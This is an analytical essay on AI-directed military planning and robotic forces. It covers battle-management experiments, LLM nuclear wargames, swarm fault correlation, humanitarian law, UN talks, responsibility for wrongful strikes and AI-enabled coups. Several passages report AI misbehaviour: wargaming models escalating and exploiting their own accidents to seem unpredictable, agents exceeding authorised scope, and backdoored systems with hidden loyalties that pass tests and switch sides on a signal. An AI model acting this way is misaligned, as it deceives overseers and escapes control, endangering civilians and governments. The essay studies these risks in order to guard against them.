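Even the 70 percent tool could save a lot of time. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a plan and stops at the first good one. If each plan has an independent 70 percent chance of being good, the officer checks about 1.4 plans on average (1 ÷ 0.7), which takes about three minutes instead of 16. But this assumes that the officer recognises a bad plan and that the next plan doesn't contain the same mistake. If the software doesn't account for clouds, all ten plans may fail for the same reason.

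In DASH 3, which began that September, officers from the United States, Britain and Canada had the harder task of planning whole operations, in which a bomber might need refuelling aircraft and an attack on air defences to support it. The tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the same standard.

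This result answers many of the general's doubts, but the comparison may overstate the machines' advantage. The scenario was "not typically covered in Air Force training", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy vessel adrift (Breaking Defense, 2026). Officers who had rehearsed such problems would presumably have scored better than 48 percent, though wars also present many problems that nobody has rehearsed.

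The 97 percent is also the score of the best tool out of seven. Suppose all seven were equally good, each right 90 percent of the time, and each faced 20 problems. A single tool would score 95 percent or more by luck 39 percent of the time, so the chance that at least one of them did would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)^7 ≈ 97%.

The official account gives no scores for the other six tools. According to the account, the simulation couldn't fully handle weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. DASH 3 therefore didn't thoroughly test for the mistake with the clouds. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation for people to build on.

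In May 2026 the Air Force linked three planning steps in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added whatever support the operation needed. If each step is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all three will be right 91 percent of the time (0.97³). If each is right 90 percent of the time, that falls to 73 percent. Later steps can also hide an early mistake, because if a tractor is mistaken for a rocket launcher, a good plan for attacking it looks the same as one for attacking a real launcher.

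In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one captain said that a task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. He was comparing this with his team's performance a week earlier, so practice may account for part of the gain. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and offered only "initial trends" on speed. ExecutiveGov's September article, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that another DASH event collected data on operators' workload, but it gives no figures for the validity of plans.

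### Letting the plans fight

The DASH figures show how many plans could have worked, but they don't measure whether those plans would have defeated an opponent. An older experiment from the US Army Research Laboratory tested plans in simulated combat, using a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from military doctrine, a description of the terrain and the position of every unit on both sides. The model had to get 16 units across a river and destroy an enemy force of 17.

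Each unit received one command at the start and followed it until the battle ended. The score rose by 10 points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy destroyed, and fell by 10 for every unit lost or forced back across. On average, the model's plans scored higher than those of earlier AI methods, even without human help. After human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert.

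The feedback consisted of two standard comments, including an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, so part of the credit for the best score belongs to whoever thought of the tactics. The model's plans also lost more friendly units than any other method. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most, but had the advantage of steering the units throughout the battle. Heavy losses may matter less to a mostly robotic force, though they would still leave it weaker for the next fight.

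The enemy in this game was very easy to plan against. Its ground troops went to fixed positions at the crossings and fired on anyone who came within range, while its one aviation unit repeatedly flew the same patrol. Goecks and Waytowich wanted later simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions and a strategy.

### Real robots and an enemy who deceives

Tests with real aircraft are still small. In October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad tactical commands to one uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, whose software turned the commands into manoeuvres, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The combat was simulated, and the Air Force didn't disclose what the tasks were. Directing 400 robots would also mean dealing with flat batteries, broken sensors and lost radio links, which might make much of the plan out of date before any fighting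 began.

A deceptive enemy causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the AI command system sees 40 tanks at a river crossing and sends two drones against each, but 30 of the tanks are inflatable decoys. An evaluator with only the system's data would call this plan valid, but it would waste 60 of the 80 drones. The system might then report 40 tanks destroyed and send ground robots across the river toward the ten real tanks.

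The enemy can also study the software. An army that captured a drone like the one at Zaporizhzhia could try disguises on it until one worked. Many tests miss this because they draw their problems from a fixed set. In a better test, the testers would reward a separate team for fooling the software and give it several attempts. They would then record what the force lost and whom it hit, as well as how many of its plans looked sound.

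DASH is still good evidence that software can help people plan. A staff that gets a usable draft in a minute has more time to check whether the tanks are real. DASH is much weaker evidence for letting the software act on the draft by itself.

### Wargames with machines in command

When an enemy reacts, machines may also turn a small fight into a larger one. RAND, an American research organisation, published a wargame about this in 2020. The forces differed in their mix of crewed and uncrewed systems and in which decisions they left to machines. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Because people played the game, it is better evidence of how commanders might use autonomy than of what software would choose.

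Later experiments gave language models the role of commander. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and did not properly account for differences between opponents. The framing of the scenario also strongly affected the models' choices. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

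Payne, of King's College London, then ran 21 simulated nuclear crises with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed superpower, playing six games against each rival and one against itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

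| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Both times, GPT-5.2 had already chosen a very high level of escalation.

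The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. At most, a losing model reduced the violence. Threats also did little to stop an opponent. After one side made a move at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Payne grants that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result is still worrying for battle command, because military orders often set deadlines. The order at the river was to stop vehicles "before dark", and software that had been cautious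 in testing and through the afternoon might behave differently as dusk approached.

These games had no human players, so they can't show that people would have done better. Some scenarios also encouraged boldness by telling the models that an opportunity might never return or that their regime might not survive. A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game to win, as many people would if nobody could die. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which could be more or less aggressive.

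The AI command system for the 400 robots would also differ greatly from a president. It would have no nuclear weapons, and if it assigned tasks by auction, it would not consider resolve or reputation. But it could easily give ground as rarely as the models did if its orders reward holding the river and don't specify when to leave. A commander can address this by including conditions for retreat in the order, such as pulling back if the force loses 100 robots or if the enemy withdraws two kilometres.

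### One fault in 400 robots

Human soldiers make many mistakes but seldom all make the same one at once, whereas robots that run the same software can. Suppose each of the 400 robots has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying a target on a given day. On average, four robots will err per day, whether their faults are independent or come from one shared cause. With independent faults, a few robots will err on most days, while a shared cause will make all 400 err together on about one day in 100 and none on the other days.

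| | Independent faults | One fault that all the robots share |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of robots that go wrong in a day | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a day with no errors | 2% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 10 go wrong | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 400 go wrong | Practically zero | 1% |

Three supervisors might catch some of four errors spread over a day. They would have almost no chance of coping with 400 at once, and after months without trouble, they would have come to trust the system.

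Real forces fall somewhere between the two columns. If n is the number of robots, p the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two robots (0 if they are independent and 1 if the robots always fail together), the standard deviation of the number that go wrong is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

For this force, the standard deviation is 2 robots when the correlation ρ is 0, about 13 when ρ is 0.1, and 40 when ρ is 1. Even a weak common cause therefore makes very bad days much more likely, and a large force has many common causes. Its robots may be trained on the same pictures, use the same map and receive the same translation of the commander's order. At Minab, the common cause was an outdated database entry.

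Shared faults are also harder to find in tests. Suppose the software fails only when a low sun shines on a wet road, which happens on one day in a hundred. If testers send out all 400 robots on ten randomly chosen days, they get 4,000 results, but the chance that any of them reveals the fault is just

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

Testing on more days or deliberately looking for unusual conditions would help, but testing twice as many robots on the same ten days would not.

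An army can also limit the damage. It could send 20 robots into a new area and check what they attack before the other 380 follow. It could cap the number of attacks in any ten minutes and require a person to raise the cap, which would catch a sudden wave of errors even if nobody understood the cause. It could also require two programs from different developers to agree on a target. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. Programs trained on the same pictures would offer much less protection.

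Human soldiers also share faults. Patriot crews, for example, were drilled to react quickly to whatever the computer displayed. Once someone has found the fault, software is quicker to fix, because engineers can correct 400 robots overnight, whereas retraining 400 soldiers takes weeks. But a bad update spreads just as fast. In 2026 tests, AI agents exceeded the scope people had authorised. If shared command software did the same, every robot it directed could be affected.

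### When two automated forces react to each other

A single mistake can also grow because the enemy answers it. Suppose Blue's and Red's robots patrol opposite banks of a river, and a Blue robot fires at a harmless Red scout. Red's software answers each attack with b attacks of its own, and Blue's answers each of those with a. After one exchange, Blue's single attack has led to ab more, so the fighting grows if

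ab > 1.

If each side answers every two attacks with three, a and b are both 1.5 and ab is 2.25. If each reply takes two seconds, an exchange takes four. After six exchanges, or 24 seconds, Blue is launching 2.25^6, or about 130, attacks per round. A supervisor who needs 25 seconds to understand what is happening would intervene too late to stop the small incident from becoming a battle.

Blue can prevent this without Red's agreement. If it launches only one attack for every two of Red's, ab falls to 0.75 and the exchange dies out. Counting the first shot, Blue makes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or four, attacks in all. But Blue then also answers weakly when Red attacks in earnest. A sensible compromise would be to let the software reply at the low rate by itself and require a person to approve anything stronger. The limit wouldn't apply to intercepting incoming missiles, because that doesn't hit anything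 on Red's side.

Competition between the two sides pushes the other way. Blue's commanders can't see the settings in Red's software, and if they expect Red to hit back hard, they may want to strike harder first. In Payne's games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent believe they were dangerously unpredictable. Two governments could agree on a hotline for reporting such mistakes, but a call takes minutes, so the hotline would work only if the machines on both sides paused long enough for someone to make one.

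### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude model ranked targets inside Maven, argued publicly over the reliability of AI in weapons. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that such weapons would put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology more reliable.

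The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. It said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly answering different questions. Anthropic made a claim about how well its product works, and a developer is well placed to know where its own model fails. The Pentagon mainly addressed who should decide. It has its own tests and reviews for autonomous weapons, knows things about the battlefield that a supplier doesn't, and answers to an elected government. Anthropic could reply that a department can waive its reviews or change its policy later, whereas a contract would bind it. But a contract written in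 advance, the Pentagon could respond, may forbid something harmless and useful, such as automatic fire at drones over open sea.

To settle the technical question, the department would have to test a particular weapon in a particular setting against people trying to fool it, and count how often it attacks the wrong thing. DASH and Payne's games can't settle it because no weapon in them had to find a real target.

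## What the law requires, who answers for the force and who can refuse an order

Even if testing showed that the 400 robots rarely attack the wrong thing, that alone wouldn't make their attacks lawful. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on the people who plan attacks and decide on them. Much of the detail comes from a 1977 treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts its central duties on attacks as customary law that binds every state.

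### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that attackers must tell soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at what is military. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and warn them if circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

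A commander can often satisfy the rule of distinction before launch by sending robots only against lasting military targets such as warships, radars or tanks. Proportionality is harder, because no formula sets how much civilian harm a military gain justifies, and both the expected harm and the expected gain can change. Suppose a commander decides in the morning that stopping a column of ten tanks justifies some risk to a family in a farmhouse beside the road. By noon eight of the tanks have turned back. The family is in as much danger as before, but the attack would now achieve much less, and a drone over the road can't detect that the battle has moved elsewhere.

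American forces have long used software to estimate how many civilians a bomb would harm, and have referred attacks above a set number to a more senior officer. The military value that must be weighed against this harm is much harder to compute, since it depends on what the commander is trying to do that day. A commander can avoid the problem by forbidding any attack when an unidentified person is within, say, 100 metres of the target. The expected civilian harm is then so small that almost any military gain outweighs it, and nobody has to weigh the two again after launch.

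The duty to take precautions is the hardest to meet with a robot that nobody can contact. The commander can choose the weapon, the hour and the warning beforehand, but the duty to call off an attack lasts until impact. Armies may fire shells, which nobody can call back, because the law requires only feasible precautions. But a shell lands within a minute or two, and a drone may search for targets for six hours. An officer who sends a drone out without a radio link gives up the power to cancel the attack for that whole time, and has to be able to justify that choice under the duty to take precautions too.

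| Duty | What a commander can settle before launch | What needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only targets that stay military | Trucks, people who may be surrendering, buildings whose use may have changed |
| Proportionality | No attack with other people nearby | Any attack likely to harm civilians, or one whose military value has fallen |
| Precautions | Weapon, time, warning and an early expiry | Cancelling when new facts come in |

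A machine can carry out some of the decisions in the last column. A drone that breaks off an attack whenever its camera detects a child is carrying out a precaution that its commander chose. But if a patrol ten kilometres away hears that the village school reopened that morning, the drone will not respond to that information unless somebody relays it to the drone.

### Two readings of the same duties

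Governments that oppose a new treaty and campaigners who want one agree that these duties bind people, not weapons. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual states this explicitly. On the American reading, a commander meets the duties by having good reason to expect the robots to attack lawfully, whether or not anyone is watching them. Existing law also forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a particular military target, and the 1977 treaty obliges its members to review each new weapon for legality. A dangerously unreliable robot would therefore already be unlawful, and a new ban might also prohibit a robot that protected civilians better than soldiers do.

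Others conclude from the same premise that people must have enough knowledge and time to make the judgments themselves. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues that machines can't make the complex judgments that international law requires, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who went further and expected that "the human at the end of the delivery chain makes the last assessment". On Burridge's view, the drone's attack on a tank at 14:31, while its link was jammed, would have broken the rules even if it hit the right tank.

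That is more than the treaty supports. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include an officer who made the decision hours earlier. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, but would allow that control to be established in various ways and at different stages. He thinks the department already applies such a standard, though disjointedly.

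The duty to call off an attack still counts against the looser reading, because it would make little sense if an earlier judgment stayed valid whatever happened afterwards. How long a judgment stays valid must depend on the target and the place, so the law plausibly allows a two-minute search of a trench and forbids a six-hour hunt for soldiers in a town. Lawyers can disagree in good faith about cases in between, which is a reason to write more specific rules. States did this in 1995 when they banned blinding laser weapons, although one could have argued that general rules against needless suffering already covered them.

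### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. They adopted the ban on blinding lasers as a protocol to the same treaty. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

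That month the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending it. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. That requirement was close to the stricter reading, so its removal shows how far the two governments are from accepting it.

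On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly urged states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. A year earlier the same committee had adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Such resolutions aren't binding, and no majority can start negotiations under the convention because every member has a veto.

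The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a conference they hold every five years. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is hardly neutral, but he records the changes of wording in detail.

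On the final night, a draft text would have had delegates "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Later that night, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase had been removed. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could still become a binding protocol, as Anews reports, but only if all members agree.

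| State or group | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| About 100 states | For binding rules |
| United States | Proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument |
| Russia | Against any mandate to negotiate |
| Israel | Voted against the UN resolution and opposed the proposal in Geneva |
| China | For a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, but abstained in the UN vote |

The position of some European governments is harder to establish. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a report in the Guardian, says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey prefer a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO countries were ready to support a protocol. In October, France joined 49 other countries in calling human control over the use of force urgent, though a government can hold that view without wanting a treaty. The United States told the conference that Presidents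 Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but did not accept a binding rule.

American reluctance goes beyond this class of weapons. In 2025 the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI, and its delegation warned against the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a system of global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or China unless they joined, though it might make some weapons harder to sell or to use alongside allies.

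The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, because the experts are to develop an instrument rather than a list of what it might contain. But it has not changed any commander's duties. Until at least 2028, an army that sends out 400 robots will have only the general rules and its own policy to follow.

### A wrongful strike and the responsibility gap

Suppose that at 15:40 one of the 300 aerial robots kills a farmer and his two daughters on a tractor. Their trailer carried drainpipes, which the software misidentified as a rocket launcher. The company that made the software knew from tests that the software often confused the two in low light, and had told the army's purchasing office, which did not pass the warning on. The commander had opened this cell of the map to attacks from noon until 16:00, after checking that it was empty. At 14:30 a patrol told the staff that families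 were coming home, but nobody closed the cell. The supervisor had 20 seconds to stop the attack and was studying another proposal.

An army does not break the law if it takes all feasible precautions and makes a reasonable mistake about a target, so the deaths of three civilians do not by themselves prove a violation. But somebody could have closed the cell with a few keystrokes during the 70 minutes after the patrol's message, so the army very probably failed to take all feasible precautions. This does not settle who should answer for the deaths.

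In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He starts from the premise that an army can fight justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, then considers three candidates for that responsibility.

1. The programmers may have disclosed that the machine could attack the wrong target, in which case those who used it anyway took the risk. If the machine also learns from experience, its makers can't foresee what it will do, and Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have grown up.
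2. The commander sent the machine out. But the more it decides for itself, the less the commander's orders determine what it does, and it becomes unfair to blame the commander for its choices.
3. The machine made the choice. But to hold someone responsible, others must be able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer.

Since no one is left to hold responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He had in mind machines far more independent than the drone at the farm. His example was an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender.

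Several people were at fault for the deaths at the farm. The purchasing office did not pass on a warning, and the staff ignored a message. There would be a gap in responsibility only if everyone had done their job and the farmer and his daughters had still died. That would have been the case if the tests had found no problem with drainpipes, the patrol had seen nobody and the supervisor had looked carefully.

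Commanders can reply that they are responsible for the risk, even if they did not choose the particular mistake. A commander who could predict fairly well how the robots would behave can answer for sending them. If nobody could predict it, sending them was already wrong, and whoever sent them can answer for that. This reply closes much of the gap by moving the blame from the drone's choice at 15:40 back to the decision to use it.

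Simpson and Müller would accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. They think what matters is whether an army distributes the risk of death fairly, and that governments should regulate the weapons so that it does. People already think this way about bridges, where engineers build to a standard and an occasional collapse may be no one's fault. The farmer's family might object that, unlike people who use a bridge, they got nothing in return for the risk. A standard for robots would therefore have to give most weight to the people who never agreed to have them overhead.

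### What courts could do

Lawyers often cite command responsibility as a way to close the accountability gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders answer for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this rule assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A drone can't commit one because it has no intentions, so there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish.

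Prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own conduct instead. For most war crimes they must prove intent or knowledge, and a commander whose staff overlooked a message had neither. The army could still discipline the people involved for neglecting their duty. The case would be different if the robots had already hit three tractors that week, the commander had read the reports, and the cell had opened again on Thursday as usual. A log of what the commander was told, and when, would then matter more than the drone's sensor data.

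A state can be liable even when no individual is guilty. It answers for what its armed forces do and owes reparation if they break the law of war, whether a soldier or a machine released the bomb. In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. Under her proposal, the farmer's relatives would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

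Liability could also reduce the temptation to delegate too much. In the earlier game, Red delegated because it ignored the harm that its machines' errors did to foreign civilians. If Red had to pay for that harm, it would lose more by delegating than it gained. But somebody has to make Red pay, and American law, for example, lets people sue the government for negligence but excludes claims from combat in wartime. Compensation also doesn't identify the officer who left the cell open, who may be on duty again the next day.

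### Tracking, tracing and the nearest person

Armies can prevent much of this confusion by deciding before launch who will answer for what. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for doing so in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The drone failed this condition because it responded to the length of a tube, while its commander cared about the difference between a weapon and farm equipment. An army could test for this failure by showing the software tractors with drainpipes, ladders and tree trunks and seeing whether its proposals change.

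The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for the result. At the farm, the developer understood the problem with drainpipes and the commander expected to take the blame, but neither met both requirements. An army that checked this condition would have found the gap before the first flight by asking the commander what the software tends to confuse with a rocket launcher.

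Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A supervisor who approves every strike without understanding the software would fail the tracing condition, while a commander who knows the software's weaknesses and uses it only on the open sea might pass. The conditions give less guidance on how well a person must understand a machine. Few commanders could explain why a neural network scores one image higher than another, so in practice the army would have to settle for knowing when the network fails and how often.

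If nobody settles beforehand who is accountable for what, an inquiry tends to blame the person who was closest to the event. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article on human-robot interaction. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Longo expects the same with drone swarms unless organisations state explicitly what each role is accountable for.

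A fatal accident in Arizona shows how legal blame can fall on the person supervising a machine rather than the company that built it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been watching a video and was at fault. But investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, and its engineers had built a car that relied on a bored person to react within seconds.

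The drone's supervisor is less able than that driver to prevent the death, but the log looks just as bad: "Veto available for 20 seconds. Not used." An inquiry could test whether the veto was real by giving ten other supervisors the same screens, two proposals and 20 seconds. If nine of them also miss the tractor, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job.

| Person | Knowledge and power | What they should answer for |
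|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew about the drainpipes and reported it | Little, if the warning was clear |
| Purchasing officer | Had the warning | Keeping it from the unit |
| Staff officer | Had the patrol's message for 70 minutes | Leaving the cell open |
| Commander | Opened the cell and organised the staff | A four-hour permission with no routine for ending it early |
| Supervisor | Had 20 seconds and another case on the screen | Little, unless most colleagues would have stopped the attack |

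The state also owes the family compensation. When responsibility is spread this way, five people who are each a little to blame may all escape serious consequences. The army can reduce that risk by naming one officer before each operation who must answer publicly for all of it, and by giving that officer the authority to delay the launch.

### Soldiers who refuse and robots that do not

All this assumes a government that wants its forces to obey the law. A robotic force raises another danger if the order itself is a crime. Soldiers must obey lawful orders but refuse plainly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and they can't excuse themselves later by saying a superior told them to do it. A leader who wants to fire on protesters or arrest the parliament therefore needs many people to go along. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament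 building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A small group could then seize power without persuading many others to help. They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly build systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could hide a loyalty in a system that appears to serve the state, so that it behaves well in every test and changes sides on a signal. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

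The 400-robot force would be useful in each case. A president could have the AI command system set to accept any order he gave. A developer could plant a hidden instruction in an update that every robot would receive the same night. The robots would not need to outnumber the human army. A few hundred in the capital might be enough if the rest of the army waited to see who was winning.

But soldiers are not a very reliable safeguard. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders in July 1942 to murder the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. The commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward at first, and the others killed some 1,500 people. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went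 to prison, and other officers led the army in.

If Arkin is right about soldiers' anger, a robotic force might well commit fewer atrocities without orders than a human force would, but still be more dangerous under a criminal government. Which effect matters more depends on the government, and a country buying robots can't know who will be leading it in twenty years.

Even if most people obey orders, it matters how many people a leader needs. Suppose that 2 percent of an army of 10,000 would fire on a peaceful crowd without hesitation. Those 200 people would fill only half of a 400-soldier battalion. But if a force of 400 robots needs three supervisors per shift and three shifts, or nine people, the same 200 could run 22 such forces, with 8,800 robots. A leader can select nine supervisors for their willingness to obey, but would have to take mostly whoever was available to fill a battalion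 of 400.

Requiring approval for each attack would do little to prevent a coup, because the people giving approval could all be loyal to the leader. The technicians who charge and repair the robots might be harder for the leader to get around, because there are many more of them. But they would have to know what the robots were about to do, and robots that were already charged could act before the technicians found out.

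### Other ways to stop an unlawful order

Oktenli's lock on the weapon could also help a country divide the authority to use robots at home. Within the country's borders, the lock would open only with codes from, say, the defence ministry, a judge and the leader of the opposition, and it would close again after 48 hours. If each of them independently refused a bad order half the time, all three would approve it only one time in eight (0.5³). If the president appointed all three, the lock would not restrain the president, so who appoints the code holders matters much more than how many there are.

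Countries such as Ukraine, which have to fight on their own territory, could object that requiring three signatures before robots can fire would help an invader, who might kill one of the signatories. The signature lock could stay open in border regions that parliament had named in advance and remain closed in the capital and around parliament and the courts. This would leave the country with less protection against an enemy who reaches the capital, a risk that a large country may accept more easily than a small one.

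Engineers could also have the AI command system check whether an order is lawful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Software has some advantages over a conscript here, since nobody can threaten its family and repeating an order doesn't make it more likely to comply. But one change to the program removes the refusal from all 400 robots at once. A leader could also feed the system false reports that the crowd in the square is armed. And in a constitutional crisis, judges may disagree about who is president.

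Enemies would also try to trigger the check, perhaps by mixing signals that suggest a protest into an ordinary attack. The check would work best if it covered only a few plain cases, such as firing on an unarmed crowd or surrounding the parliament, and if the robots then held their fire and alerted people outside the chain of command. A system that interpreted all of the law itself would be harder to fool in some cases, but few people would want a machine that decides when to disobey its government.

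Both the lock and the check depend on the software being what it appears to be, so independent teams would have to examine each update for hidden loyalties before it reaches the robots. Copies of the orders would go at once to a body that the leader doesn't control, such as a committee of parliament. An audit can still lead to justice a month after an ordinary wrongful strike, but a month after a successful coup the auditors may be in prison. Inspectors can also miss an instruction that only a particular phrase activates. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest buying military AI from more than one developer, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's product would not affect the whole force. This would cost more, and the different systems would have to work together in battle, but it would also limit the damage from shared faults.
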